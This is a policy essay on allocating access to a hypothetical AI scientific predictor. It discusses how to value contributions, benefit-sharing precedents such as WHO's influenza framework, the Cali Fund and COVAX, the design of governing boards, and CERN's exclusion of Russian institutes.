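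ESA's contribution to JWST also included 15 astronomers to help run the telescope throughout the mission. In return for everything it supplied, ESA was guaranteed a fixed share of observing time, so the partners don't have to revalue the rocket every year. A fixed share works for equipment that a partner delivers once, but it would work badly for processors, which lose value quickly.

The fairest general measure of a contribution is what the facility saves by not buying the same thing elsewhere. Electricity is the easiest to value. A country that supplies a steady two megawatts for a year provides 17,520 megawatt-hours. At a hypothetical price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the facility saves about $1.05 million, roughly a tenth of its costs, so the country should get about 1,000 units.

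The operator should take more care when valuing donated computing. A supplier will want credit at its list price, but the facility might have paid much less. With the discount that OpenAI offers Genesis Mission researchers, for example, credit at list price would be four times the discounted price. The operator should also revalue donated processors each year as rental prices fall, and give no credit for processors in a data centre that isn't secure enough to run the predictor.

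The SKA has so far kept computing separate from telescope time. *SRC Network Vision and Principles* (Bolton, Breen and Chrysostomou, 2023) describes a network of regional centres where astronomers will process their data. According to SKAO, member countries are expected to pool the computing for it, and a board will monitor what each supplies and try to resolve mismatches with demand. The network is formally outside the SKA project, so supplying this computing does not appear to earn a country telescope time. The observatory will also count only hours of telescope time at first, even if one project needs far more processing than another, though Chrysostomou and colleagues say it may revisit this. A predictor's operator could account for such differences from the start by counting use in query units, which already include computing and safety review.

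The value of an expert depends on whether the facility is short of reviewers or computing power. At the earlier rate, one question in twenty needs a day of review, so a virologist who works 220 days a year can do the reviewing for 4,400 questions. That virologist adds no capacity if computing is the bottleneck, but is worth far more than a salary if processors sit idle while questions wait for review.

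Data is the hardest contribution to value, because a health ministry's patient records or a weather service's archive may have no market price. The operator could train two small versions of the predictor, one with the data and one without, and compare how well they answer questions with known answers. The test would undervalue records of a rare disease if few of the questions concerned it. Data also resembles ESA's rocket, because a country can't easily take it back once the predictor has been trained on it. So the country should settle how many units it will receive, and for how many years, before it hands over the data.

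## What do developing countries ask for, and what have they received elsewhere?

A country that can't pay for a share of a predictor, or offer a site or electricity instead, needs another argument for access. Its government could argue that its people supplied data and labour, that the knowledge behind the system is a common inheritance, that its people have the greatest need, or that the country should get something in return for accepting restrictions. These claims favour different countries and justify different amounts of access, so it helps to consider them separately.

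### Four claims to a share

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from transformative technologies such as advanced AI. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would owe something if the argument is right.

The claim to compensation rests on fair reciprocity, the idea that people who contribute to a joint effort should get something back. Building an AI system takes minerals, data, public infrastructure and educated workers from much of the world. One objection is that companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, and that some countries contributed almost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that many contributors are underpaid, and that nobody can trace every contribution, so sharing the benefits widely is the best approximation. This answer is weaker for a predictor,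 because its operator could list its datasets and test how much some of them improve its predictions. Compensation would then go to the countries with valuable data, and not all of those countries are poor.

The common-inheritance claim is that every invention builds on centuries of shared knowledge, so those who profit from that knowledge should give something back, regardless of what anyone alive contributed. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people don't owe payment for a public benefit they merely receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively exploit public knowledge on an industrial scale. Even if they are right, it remains unclear how much developers owe. An operator could say that publishing every answer after six months meets this obligation, although Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that sharing findings is always enough.

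The most urgent claim is based on need. If a technology is the best available way to secure people's health or food, those who control it may have a duty to help when governments fail to. But the claim ends once basic needs are met, and cash or medicines might help more than answers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that rich countries are not transferring enough money. Need is also a reason to prioritize certain questions more than certain countries. Answering a malaria question could save as many lives whether a laboratory in Oxford or Accra asked it, so this claim alone doesn't guarantee African scientists any units.

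A government could also ask for access in return for a promise not to build an unsafe predictor of its own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention only a related idea, that people exposed to a technology's risks may deserve compensation. But a country with no prospect of building a predictor gives up little by making this promise, so the most access would go to countries that could plausibly threaten to build one. Poorer countries could still offer to keep stolen copies out of their data centres, which would have some value to the operator. This kind of claim depends on bargaining power, and the best-known case of a developing country using such power involved influenza.

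### Indonesia and the influenza framework

Countries used to send influenza samples freely to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). Late in 2006 Indonesia decided to stop sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* reports that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and that WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the supplying countries' consent. The virologist Malik Peiris says in *One world, one health* that Indonesia couldn't afford the vaccine.

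Indonesia withheld samples for most of 2007, which made it harder to watch for a strain that could spread between people. It resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the dispute continued. Developing countries wanted each sample's contract to specify benefits and address patents. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* notes that developed countries opposed both, and that talks in 2009 failed to settle the matter.

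WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) explains that countries are expected to share influenza viruses with pandemic potential quickly. In return, manufacturers that use the laboratory network pay WHO an annual contribution, currently $28 million in total, most of which is spent on strengthening preparedness in countries where it is weak. Companies outside the network that receive virus material also sign a binding contract to provide benefits, such as supplies in the next influenza pandemic.

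WHO's standard contract requires makers of vaccines and antivirals to accept at least two of six options. A company can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve that much for WHO at affordable prices. It can donate or reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments. It can also license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either for a fair royalty or free. WHO may negotiate a vaccine percentage between 5% and 20%.

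WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework has collected $350 million and signed more than 100 supply contracts. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The framework has supported 86 countries. An equal split of the money would have given each about $270,000 a year, enough to improve a laboratory but not to build a vaccine industry. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the framework's support with helping his agency become the first in Africa to reach WHO's third maturity level for regulating both vaccines and medicines.

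No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether manufacturers would deliver the vaccine they have promised, or whether their governments would let them export it. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts about WHO's bargaining power. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the contracts cover virus material but not genetic sequences. A manufacturer that can work from a published sequence may therefore not need the sample that would oblige it to sign a contract.

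Even so, the framework has raised substantial funds because WHO's network can attach conditions to something companies want. Developing countries would have similar leverage over a predictor's operator if the operator needed their patient records or their help with clinical trials. They would lose most of that leverage once the operator had trained the predictor on the records or finished the trial.

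Ebola shows what can happen when access isn't settled in advance. Patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo took part in the trial that first showed two treatments to be effective. The medical charity MSF (2026), whose clinics hosted the trial, reports that WHO and the affected countries could not obtain one of the treatments, Inmazeb, until September 2025, when the manufacturer agreed to donate 500 courses. MSF, which campaigns for cheaper medicines, estimates the price of Inmazeb at $6,900 a course.

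### From biological samples to genetic data

The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, recognises each country's rights over the genetic resources in its territory. Under the Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014, users need permission to collect physical samples and must agree how to share the benefits. Users and providers make these agreements case by case, and there is no common fund, so there is no total to compare with the influenza framework's $350 million.

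A good benefit-sharing law doesn't guarantee a good agreement. Brazil and Namibia both have such laws, but *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* observes that Brazil can negotiate from a stronger position because it has its own research and pharmaceutical industry. A country that can use its genetic resources itself has less need to accept a poor offer.

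The Nagoya Protocol also doesn't clearly cover genetic sequences in public databases. The Cali Fund, launched in February 2025, is meant to fill this gap. Companies that profit from sequence data are invited to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, without anyone tracing which sequences they used. Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways* says this applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Sakshi Post's *Now, companies to use data from genetic resources to contribute* lists AI services that use sequence data among the businesses expected to pay.

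The Cali Fund's designers hoped for about $1 billion a year, but by 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). The article cites a London School of Economics study that identified 21,690 potential contributors, which together could pay about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. A more cautious estimate is $929 million. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* reports a calculation that the 15 largest drug companies alone could have paid $756 million based on their 2025 results.

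Companies have little reason to pay voluntarily when their competitors don't, as Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI points out in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* They also worry about paying twice, once to the fund and again under national laws. The drug industry's federation says the fund overlaps with existing legislation and that not every medicine relies on sequence data. The simpler explanation for a total so close to zero is that companies can download all the data without paying. The complaints about the fund's design are fair, but they don't explain why the total is so low.

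At their October 2026 summit in Armenia, governments put off decisions on the fund's rules until 2028. Sharing the money fairly would also be difficult, because only 16% of the sequences in the main public databases record a country of origin. The operator of a predictor could avoid that problem by recording where each dataset came from before training.

Organisms from the high seas have no country of origin, so claims to their benefits rest on the idea that they are a common resource. The UN treaty on high-seas biodiversity, which entered into force in January 2026, requires each developed member to pay into a fund every year. Until members agree on a different arrangement, each pays an amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. This will raise modest sums because the budget mostly covers administration, and members have yet to agree on any charge linked to commercial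 use. But the payments are compulsory and nobody has to prove who used which organism, so the fund should avoid the Cali Fund's main weakness.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. The agreement can't take effect without the annex. According to The Independent Panel (2025), the agreement includes a target for sharing 20% of real-time production of pandemic products, but the annex has to establish how the exchange will work.

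KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes a disagreement over sharing new pathogen data. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to be able to use the data immediately. They point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome, which helped others develop vaccines quickly. Lower-income countries, which had to wait for those vaccines, want a guarantee before they share anything. Some propose a closed database whose users would have to register and sign contracts with WHO.

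Both sides have a good point, and the Cali Fund's record supports the poorer countries' suspicion of purely voluntary payments. Registration need not take long if users sign a standard contract before an outbreak. The registration requirement would still fail if one laboratory posted the sequence publicly, because companies could then use it without signing anything.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). They have held nine rounds since July 2025 without reaching agreement, and more are planned for January, February and March 2027 (news.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). In November 2026, members recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Until the annex is finished, it doesn't oblige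 anyone to share pathogens, vaccines or money.

### How bilateral purchases overtook COVAX

COVAX was a voluntary scheme for jointly buying COVID-19 vaccines, led by WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic research coalition CEPI. In its terms for participants, Gavi guaranteed every participating economy access to vaccines and set a goal of at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, about half of them for developing countries.

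COVAX planned to begin by giving each country enough vaccine for 20% of its population. According to *Between Ambitious Strategies and Reality*, WHO reasoned that every country could then protect its most vulnerable people first. The formula was easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it ignored how badly each country was affected. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* compares Ghana, which had 30 million people and 700 deaths when it received COVAX's first shipment, with Peru, which had 32 million people and more than 48,000 deaths.

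If the example facility divided a reserve of 1,000 units between two such countries by population, the first would get 484 and the second 516. If it divided the reserve by deaths, the first would get 14 and the second 986. Neither split is obviously right, since past deaths are a poor guide to which country's scientists have useful questions, and some governments count deaths more accurately than others.

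COVAX expected to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but had shipped only 38 million, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that it had delivered 957 million by the end of the year, less than half its goal, and that COVAX's contracts reserved a fifth of those for high-income countries. The paper adds that low-income countries had received 73 million of the 9.72 billion doses administered worldwide, or less than 1%. COVAX came close to delivering 2 billion doses only by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

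Richer governments had bought vaccines directly from the manufacturers. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements that governments signed before most of the vaccines were approved, including nine each by the United States and the United Kingdom. COVAX's rules did not prohibit members from doing this. A government that relied on COVAX could expect doses for a fifth of its population. It could hope to cover everyone if it also bought directly, so it had good reason to do so even though these purchases left COVAX short.

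COVAX's contracts were also weaker than its target suggested. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* reports that early on COVAX had purchase or supply agreements for 370 million doses, and only a memorandum of understanding and a statement of intent for another 700 million. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted vaccine exports in 2021. Bilateral purchases were therefore a major cause of the shortage, but not the only one.

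A reserve of predictor time could fail in the same way. Suppose the example facility has sold 9,000 of its 10,000 units in advance and promised the other 1,000 to poorer countries. A hardware fault then cuts capacity to 8,000. If the buyers' contracts have priority, they get all 8,000 and the reserve gets nothing. If every allocation is cut by the same 20%, the reserve still gets 800. The operator would have to write proportional cuts into the contracts before it sold any units, because few buyers would agree to them once there was a shortage.

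### What governments ask for on AI

Developing countries' demands concern AI in general, because no government has had a scientific predictor to ask for. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building that China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It calls for help with training, technical assistance and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that September, asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 supports wider access to basic AI resources through a voluntary charter.

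Governments mostly justify these requests by need and fairness. They ask for the means to develop and use AI themselves more than for compensation for data already supplied. The UN has so far provided expertise and a forum. Its scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from different regions, published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global AI fund.

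The African request is about 170 times what the influenza framework collected in 15 years. Private investors might supply some of the money, but the Cali Fund's record gives little reason to expect large voluntary payments from companies. An AI fund would have a better chance of raising money if companies had to contribute to get something they wanted, such as health data or public contracts.

### Why queries alone may deliver little

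Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that about two billion people have no internet access, and they count something as a material benefit only if people can use it. A scientist with free queries but no laboratory can learn which experiments are worth doing but can't do them. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a share of AI's economic gains with technology transfer, training and controls on dangerous capabilities.

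The example facility shows when such support is worth more than extra queries. Suppose it has $1 million a year for teams in poorer countries. At the earlier cost of $1,000 per unit, that would pay for 20 projects of 50 units each, or $50,000 of queries per project. If each team can test five answers a year, at an invented cost of $20,000 per test, its experiments cost $100,000, twice as much as its queries.

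If the facility spends its $1 million on queries alone and only four of the 20 teams can pay for their own laboratory tests, four projects will be tested. Paying for both queries and tests would cost $150,000 per project and support six. Paying for both is therefore better if fewer than about a third of the teams can fund their own tests. If the facility also gave each team ten units instead of 50, since a team can test only five answers anyway, a project would cost $110,000 and the budget would cover nine. The best arrangement would probably give free queries to teams that have laboratories and full support to those that don't.

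Some questions would also get poor answers because nobody has collected the relevant data. A predictor trained mostly on patients in rich countries might not predict accurately whether a treatment would work in Malawi. A survey or small clinical study there could help, and it would improve the predictor's answers for everyone who later asked about similar patients, so the operator would have reason to pay for the study as part of its own research. Malawi's government could ask for query units and laboratory equipment in return for the results.

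## Who should sit on the allocating board, and what makes refusals acceptable?

Somebody at the facility would have to agree to Malawi's terms, and other governments would want the same units. At the example facility, 1,000 of the 1,200 proposals fail, so the allocating board needs legitimacy, meaning that people accept its right to decide even when it decides against them.

People may accept a board because of its results, for instance if the projects it picks lead to better medicines. They may also accept it because they or their representatives took part, or because its procedure is fair, meaning that it applies the same published rules to everyone, listens before it decides and gives its reasons. A board can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a panel of eminent scientists could get good results with almost no participation, and a board with a seat for every region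 could still choose badly.

### Experiments on being heard

Research on fair procedure began with simulated court cases. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that participants were more willing to accept a judge's decision after a fair trial, whether they had won or lost. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being heard matters even when it cannot affect the decision. They set students a target for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the target was final, some only afterward, and some not at all. Those who spoke before it was final thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than did those who had no say.

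People may think a process is fairer when they have the chance to speak, even if they don't use it. In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the process was, while speaking did not. Bies's *Beyond 'Voice'* reports that people also judge a procedure as fairer when the decision-maker justifies the decision, whether or not they had a say. A predictor's operator could therefore make refusals seem fairer with little effort by letting applicants answer reviewers' criticisms and by explaining its decisions. It could also abuse the effect by holding hearings that it meant to ignore.

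People can think a process was fair and still not accept the result. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments in Sweden. In nine of them, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, which they either gave to a medical charity or kept for a party. In the other 18, people read about an imagined decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. The researchers varied both the procedure and the result, then asked people how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

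Getting the result they wanted raised people's acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when the better procedure was a direct vote. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made any difference. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people also rated the procedure as fairer if they had won. A further survey of 1,001 Swedish adults about a ban on begging found no statistically significant overall effect of procedure on acceptance. Sveinung Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that winners thought decisions much more acceptable than losers did.

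Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, conclude from earlier studies that people's view of a decision depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their view of the body that made it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. In one of the early studies, by Tom Tyler and two colleagues, the fairness of the outcome explained almost twice as much of the variation in people's satisfaction with the outcome as the fairness of the procedure did. A country that considers the procedure fair might therefore resent losing a vote but stay in the scheme because it trusts the board.

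Esaiasson and colleagues studied policies that affect many people at once, whereas most earlier research concerned decisions about one person, such as a building permit. An allocating board would make both kinds of decision. Turning down a laboratory's proposal is like refusing a permit, so a hearing and an explanation may well help the laboratory accept the refusal. Fixing the share for non-paying countries is a policy, and the governments that lose will probably care mostly about how large the share is.

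All these experiments tested individuals, many of them students, and governments may react differently. A delegate who feels well treated still has to report the loss to a minister who didn't see the process. Governments may also distrust a board they see as foreign. In *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) ran two experiments on responses to an authority from another group and found that fair procedure affected acceptance and intentions to protest only when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. A board dominated by one country could gain little acceptance for its decisions even if it followed its rules perfectly.

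### Seats and blocking votes

When countries expect a board to be biased against them, the usual remedy is to give them seats on it. Few boards have room for every country, so countries form constituencies, groups that share a seat and choose one person to fill it. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has a board of this kind. According to its *Constituencies*, the United States, Germany and Japan each have their own seat, while the countries of eastern and southern Africa share one.

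The Global Fund (2022) bylaws divide the 20 voting members into two groups of ten. One contains eight donors, a private foundation and a company representative. The other contains seven developing-country members and three from charities and affected communities. The board tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a motion needs a double majority, meaning two-thirds of each group. A motion backed by all ten members of the donor group but only six of the other group would therefore fail, despite winning 16 of the 20 votes.

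Three environmental funds use other formulas. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries, the Green Climate Fund is the UN's main climate fund, and the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage helps countries recover from the effects of climate change. The table draws on the Global Fund's bylaws, the GEF's rules of procedure (GEF, 2024), two reports on the Green Climate Fund (*Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* by Bose, 2019, and one by EnviroNews Nigeria), and Climate Funds Update's (2026) account of the Loss and Damage fund. It assumes that every member votes.

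| Board | Voting seats | Needed if consensus fails | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 20 | two-thirds of each side | 4 members of one side |
| Green Climate Fund | 24 | four-fifths, with fewer than four opponents from either side | 4 members of one side, or any 5 |
| GEF | 32 | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | countries with over 40% of either |
| Loss and Damage | 26 | four-fifths | any 6 |

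Until 1994 the GEF used the World Bank's voting system, in which a country's votes depended on its share of the Bank's capital. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) explains that the change followed developing countries' calls for democratic decision-making. Large donors still have a lot of power. Suppose 20 non-paying countries join A, B and C on the example facility's board under the GEF's rule. A pays 50% of the costs, so it can block any decision alone. The non-payers make up 20 of the 23 countries, so no decision can pass without most of them. The GEF also counts everything a country has ever contributed, so a large donor that stopped paying would keep much of its voting power for years.

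A board split into two equal sides is hard to enlarge. When new donors wanted to join the Global Fund's board, another vote would have made the sides unequal, so the fund gave them a shared non-voting seat. The seat was open to donors that had each pledged at least $10 million. Aidspan, which follows the fund independently, describes this as an interim measure. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped lead COVAX, has made the division less sharp by also seating individuals who represent neither governments nor organisations.

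The rule for deciding without a vote can matter as much as who holds the seats. The Global Fund can approve a grant without a vote unless four members of one group object. But a proposal not to fund stands unless four members of *each* group object, so a refusal is harder to overturn than an approval. If a predictor's operator copied this rule, poorer countries could all object to a refusal and still fail to overturn it.

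### Do seats change where the money goes?

The best evidence on how a board seat affects allocation comes from the World Bank, where most developing countries take turns on the board. Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker (2010) found that loans from the Bank's main lending arm roughly doubled for developing countries while they had a seat. They thought boardroom culture explained this better than voting power did. If so, a seat on a predictor's board could benefit the member country's scientists even if the country never wins a vote, which would be unfair to the other countries in its constituency.

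Members of the Green Climate Fund's board have also changed the terms of particular projects. In 2019 the African Development Bank asked the fund for $18.5 million in loans and $1.5 million in grants to help women farmers in Ghana. Bose reports that members from Saudi Arabia, Tanzania and Liberia asked why such vulnerable women should have to borrow. The board approved the project but only encouraged the bank to discuss a larger grant with Ghana's government. At an earlier meeting, the board had cut a $9.8 million grant for another project to $2 million after developed-country members objected. The board did more to meet the richer members' objection than the poorer members', though two cases can't establish a pattern.

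A majority of board seats for developing countries doesn't guarantee that the poorest of them will get their way, because countries on the same side may want different things. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reports that Germany, the UK and other developed members wanted to reserve at least half of the Loss and Damage fund's pilot money for small island states and the least developed countries. Those two groups hold only four of the developing countries' 14 seats.

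A seat is also of little use to a member who can't travel to meetings, read the papers in time or get technical advice. The Loss and Damage fund's board argued over several meetings about how many tickets to buy for developing-country members, and in which class, before agreeing to pay for members, their alternates and one adviser each. Members also disagreed about whether to provide documents in languages other than English. Papers are due 21 days before a meeting, and a delegate who speaks for several governments has to consult them all in that time. The example facility could pay for two full-time advisers to work for its poorer members. At an invented $100,000 each, they would together take 2% of its budget.

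### What a wider board costs

Boards whose seats are split equally between two sides can take years to agree on how to make decisions. The Green Climate Fund's founding document of 2011 called for a voting procedure, but the board didn't adopt one until 3 am on 9 July 2019, after the meeting was due to end. Until then, any one country could block a project. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports that the United States had recently intervened against a Chinese bid and that a board meeting had broken down in public the year before. Sources told Bose, writing for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, that developed countries had made the new rule a condition for giving the fund more money.

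The Loss and Damage fund seems to be repeating this. Its board was supposed to set rules by mid-2025 for when members may call a vote, but had not done so by the end of that year. Even where the rules are clear, voting can be slow. GEF members can normally vote on a motion only at the meeting after they receive it in writing, and the council usually meets twice a year. That could mean a six-month wait, which is too long for a laboratory with an urgent question about an epidemic.

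Members who decide on individual projects can also trade votes, each supporting the other's favourite, and they have to read the proposals. The Loss and Damage fund's board has 26 members and 26 alternates, each of whom may bring an adviser. If a predictor's board were that large and received full proposals, up to 104 people who report to governments could see unpublished hypotheses and perhaps dangerous questions.

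### Safeguards besides seats

Most of these problems shrink if the board sets general rules and leaves individual proposals to somebody else. At the Global Fund, a Technical Review Panel of independent experts reviews applications before the board sees them, although the board still approves the funding. A predictor's board could go further by publishing the criteria and the share for each group of countries before the call opens, then either accepting the scientists' ranked list or returning it with written reasons. It would not be allowed to swap one project for another.

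This would also make conflicts of interest easier to manage. The Global Fund's members represent their constituencies but must also act in good faith in the fund's best interests, and these duties conflict when a member's own country is applying. A member can leave the room while the others discuss one project, but if the board is choosing among 1,200 proposals from almost every country represented, almost every member would have to leave.

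Refusal letters should state whether a proposal failed on scientific rank, on national shares, in a draw or for safety, because applicants can respond to each differently. An applicant whose proposal ranked low can improve it, while one whose proposal lost a draw can resubmit it unchanged.

Applicants also need a way to appeal. The Green Climate Fund's Independent Redress Mechanism can consider requests from developing countries to reconsider a refusal. For a predictor, the appeal body should correct errors, such as a reviewer with an undisclosed interest or a rule that staff misapplied. It should not rank the science again, since a second group of reviewers would often disagree with the first anyway. If 5% of the example facility's 1,000 refused applicants appealed and each case took two days, the work would take 100 days a year. If one appeal in ten succeeded, the facility would need to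 hold back 250 units, or it would have none left to give those five projects.

The board can disclose its votes without revealing anyone's question. The GEF names each member in the record of a formal vote and makes recordings of its meetings public. GFAN (2025), a network of campaigners for the Global Fund, notes that the fund publishes board papers only after each meeting. Publishing draft rules before the meeting would be better for countries without a seat, since they could object before the board decides.

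### One contested allocation

Suppose the example facility has 1,000 units left. One plan gives them to the next 20 projects in the scientific ranking, most of which come from countries A and B. The other gives them to 20 sound but lower-ranked projects on malaria and crop diseases, all from non-paying countries.

A scientific board would choose the higher-ranked projects, probably quickly. Unsuccessful applicants would find it hard to call the choice political, but they could fairly ask who decided that need should not count.

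A funders' board with votes in proportion to payment would make the same choice, because A and B have 80% of the votes. C would complain that it pays a fifth of the costs and gets almost nothing from the plan. The non-payers would have no vote, and the board that refused them would gain from doing so. In experiments by Ståhl and colleagues, fair procedure did not help an authority that people expected to be biased.

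A board with equal seats for payers and non-payers might not choose any plan. Suppose each side has ten seats and a plan needs two-thirds of the votes on each side. A plan that payers support 10 to 0 and non-payers oppose 8 to 2 fails with 12 votes out of 20. A plan that non-payers support 10 to 0 and payers oppose 7 to 3 fails with 13. The two sides could split the units equally if seven members on each side agreed, but units that expire at the end of the year would go unused if the argument lasted that long.

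The equal-seats board is still the best body to decide how many units to reserve for non-payers, provided it decides before applications arrive, when nobody knows which projects will win. Scientists can then rank the proposals for the reserved units separately from those for the rest. The board would also need a default in case it can't agree, such as keeping last year's split. Whoever did well under that split would have a reason to block any change, so the default should last only a year or two. After that, a neutral chair whom both sides had chosen in advance could set the split.

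## When may a country, a person or a question be refused?

Even after a board agrees on every country's share, it may have to decide whether to exclude a country from the scheme. It could also bar a single institution, scientist or question. These refusals prevent different harms, and each can hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

| What the operator refuses | What this guards against | Who may lose out unfairly |
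|---|---|---|
| A state | helping a government that has, say, invaded its neighbour | scientists who oppose that government |
| An institution | an employer passing answers to a weapons programme | staff and students who do unrelated work |
| A person | someone with a record of theft or misuse | anyone the screeners suspect by mistake |
| A question | an answer that makes serious harm easier, whoever asks | researchers who need the answer to develop a vaccine |

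Physics laboratories seldom get dangerous questions, so their experience with refusal mostly involves states and institutions. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has faced both kinds of case.

### How CERN ended its work with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its scientists worked there under a cooperation agreement. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, north of Moscow.

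On 8 March 2022 the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. On 25 March it condemned Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion, and stopped admitting new people from institutes in Russia and Belarus. It also suspended joint events and new projects with JINR. CERN's resolution *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) gives the Council's reasons. CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements, and the Council considered aggression by one country against another contrary to the organisation's values.

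In December 2023 CERN's Council decided to end its agreements with Belarus and Russia when they expired, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023). CERN does not publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

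The Council excluded people by employer, so a Russian citizen with a post at a French university could stay. The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, by contrast, applied to foreign nationals wherever they worked. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that the two exits affected over 400 researchers, about 90 of whom found new employers in Europe or the United States.

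CERN helped scientists who would have been in danger if they returned to Russia, but it also gave priority to those it needed to run the accelerator and experiments. Exemptions that depend on finding a new employer favour people with useful skills and good contacts. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, though CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses.

CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's planned contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs in kind for upgrades.

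### The exception for Dubna

CERN's agreement with JINR renews automatically for five years unless one side gives notice. In June 2024, according to Meduza, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end it, short of the two-thirds required. Germany's abstention had reportedly been decisive in a similar vote in March. Swissinfo found that many countries had abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed ending the link. Thirteen to one would be more than two-thirds of the votes cast, so CERN apparently required two-thirds of all members, which gave an abstention the same effect as a vote to keep the agreement.

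CERN's spokesman defended the exception on the grounds that JINR is an international organisation, and called the remaining relationship symbolic. Critics reply that JINR is international mostly in name. Almost 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff come from Russia. Tetiana Berger-Hrynova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for supporting the Russian military.

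The link still existed in 2026, when Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts* (2026) reported that CERN had 321 associated scientists from JINR, a large number for a symbolic relationship. The 2022 limits still prevented JINR from sending new people or starting new joint projects. The article describes a report in which Berger-Hrynova argues that JINR's research and training helped turn Dubna into a centre of the arms industry. She has campaigned against JINR for years, so her findings need an independent check. JINR declined to comment on them. Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR in August 2025.

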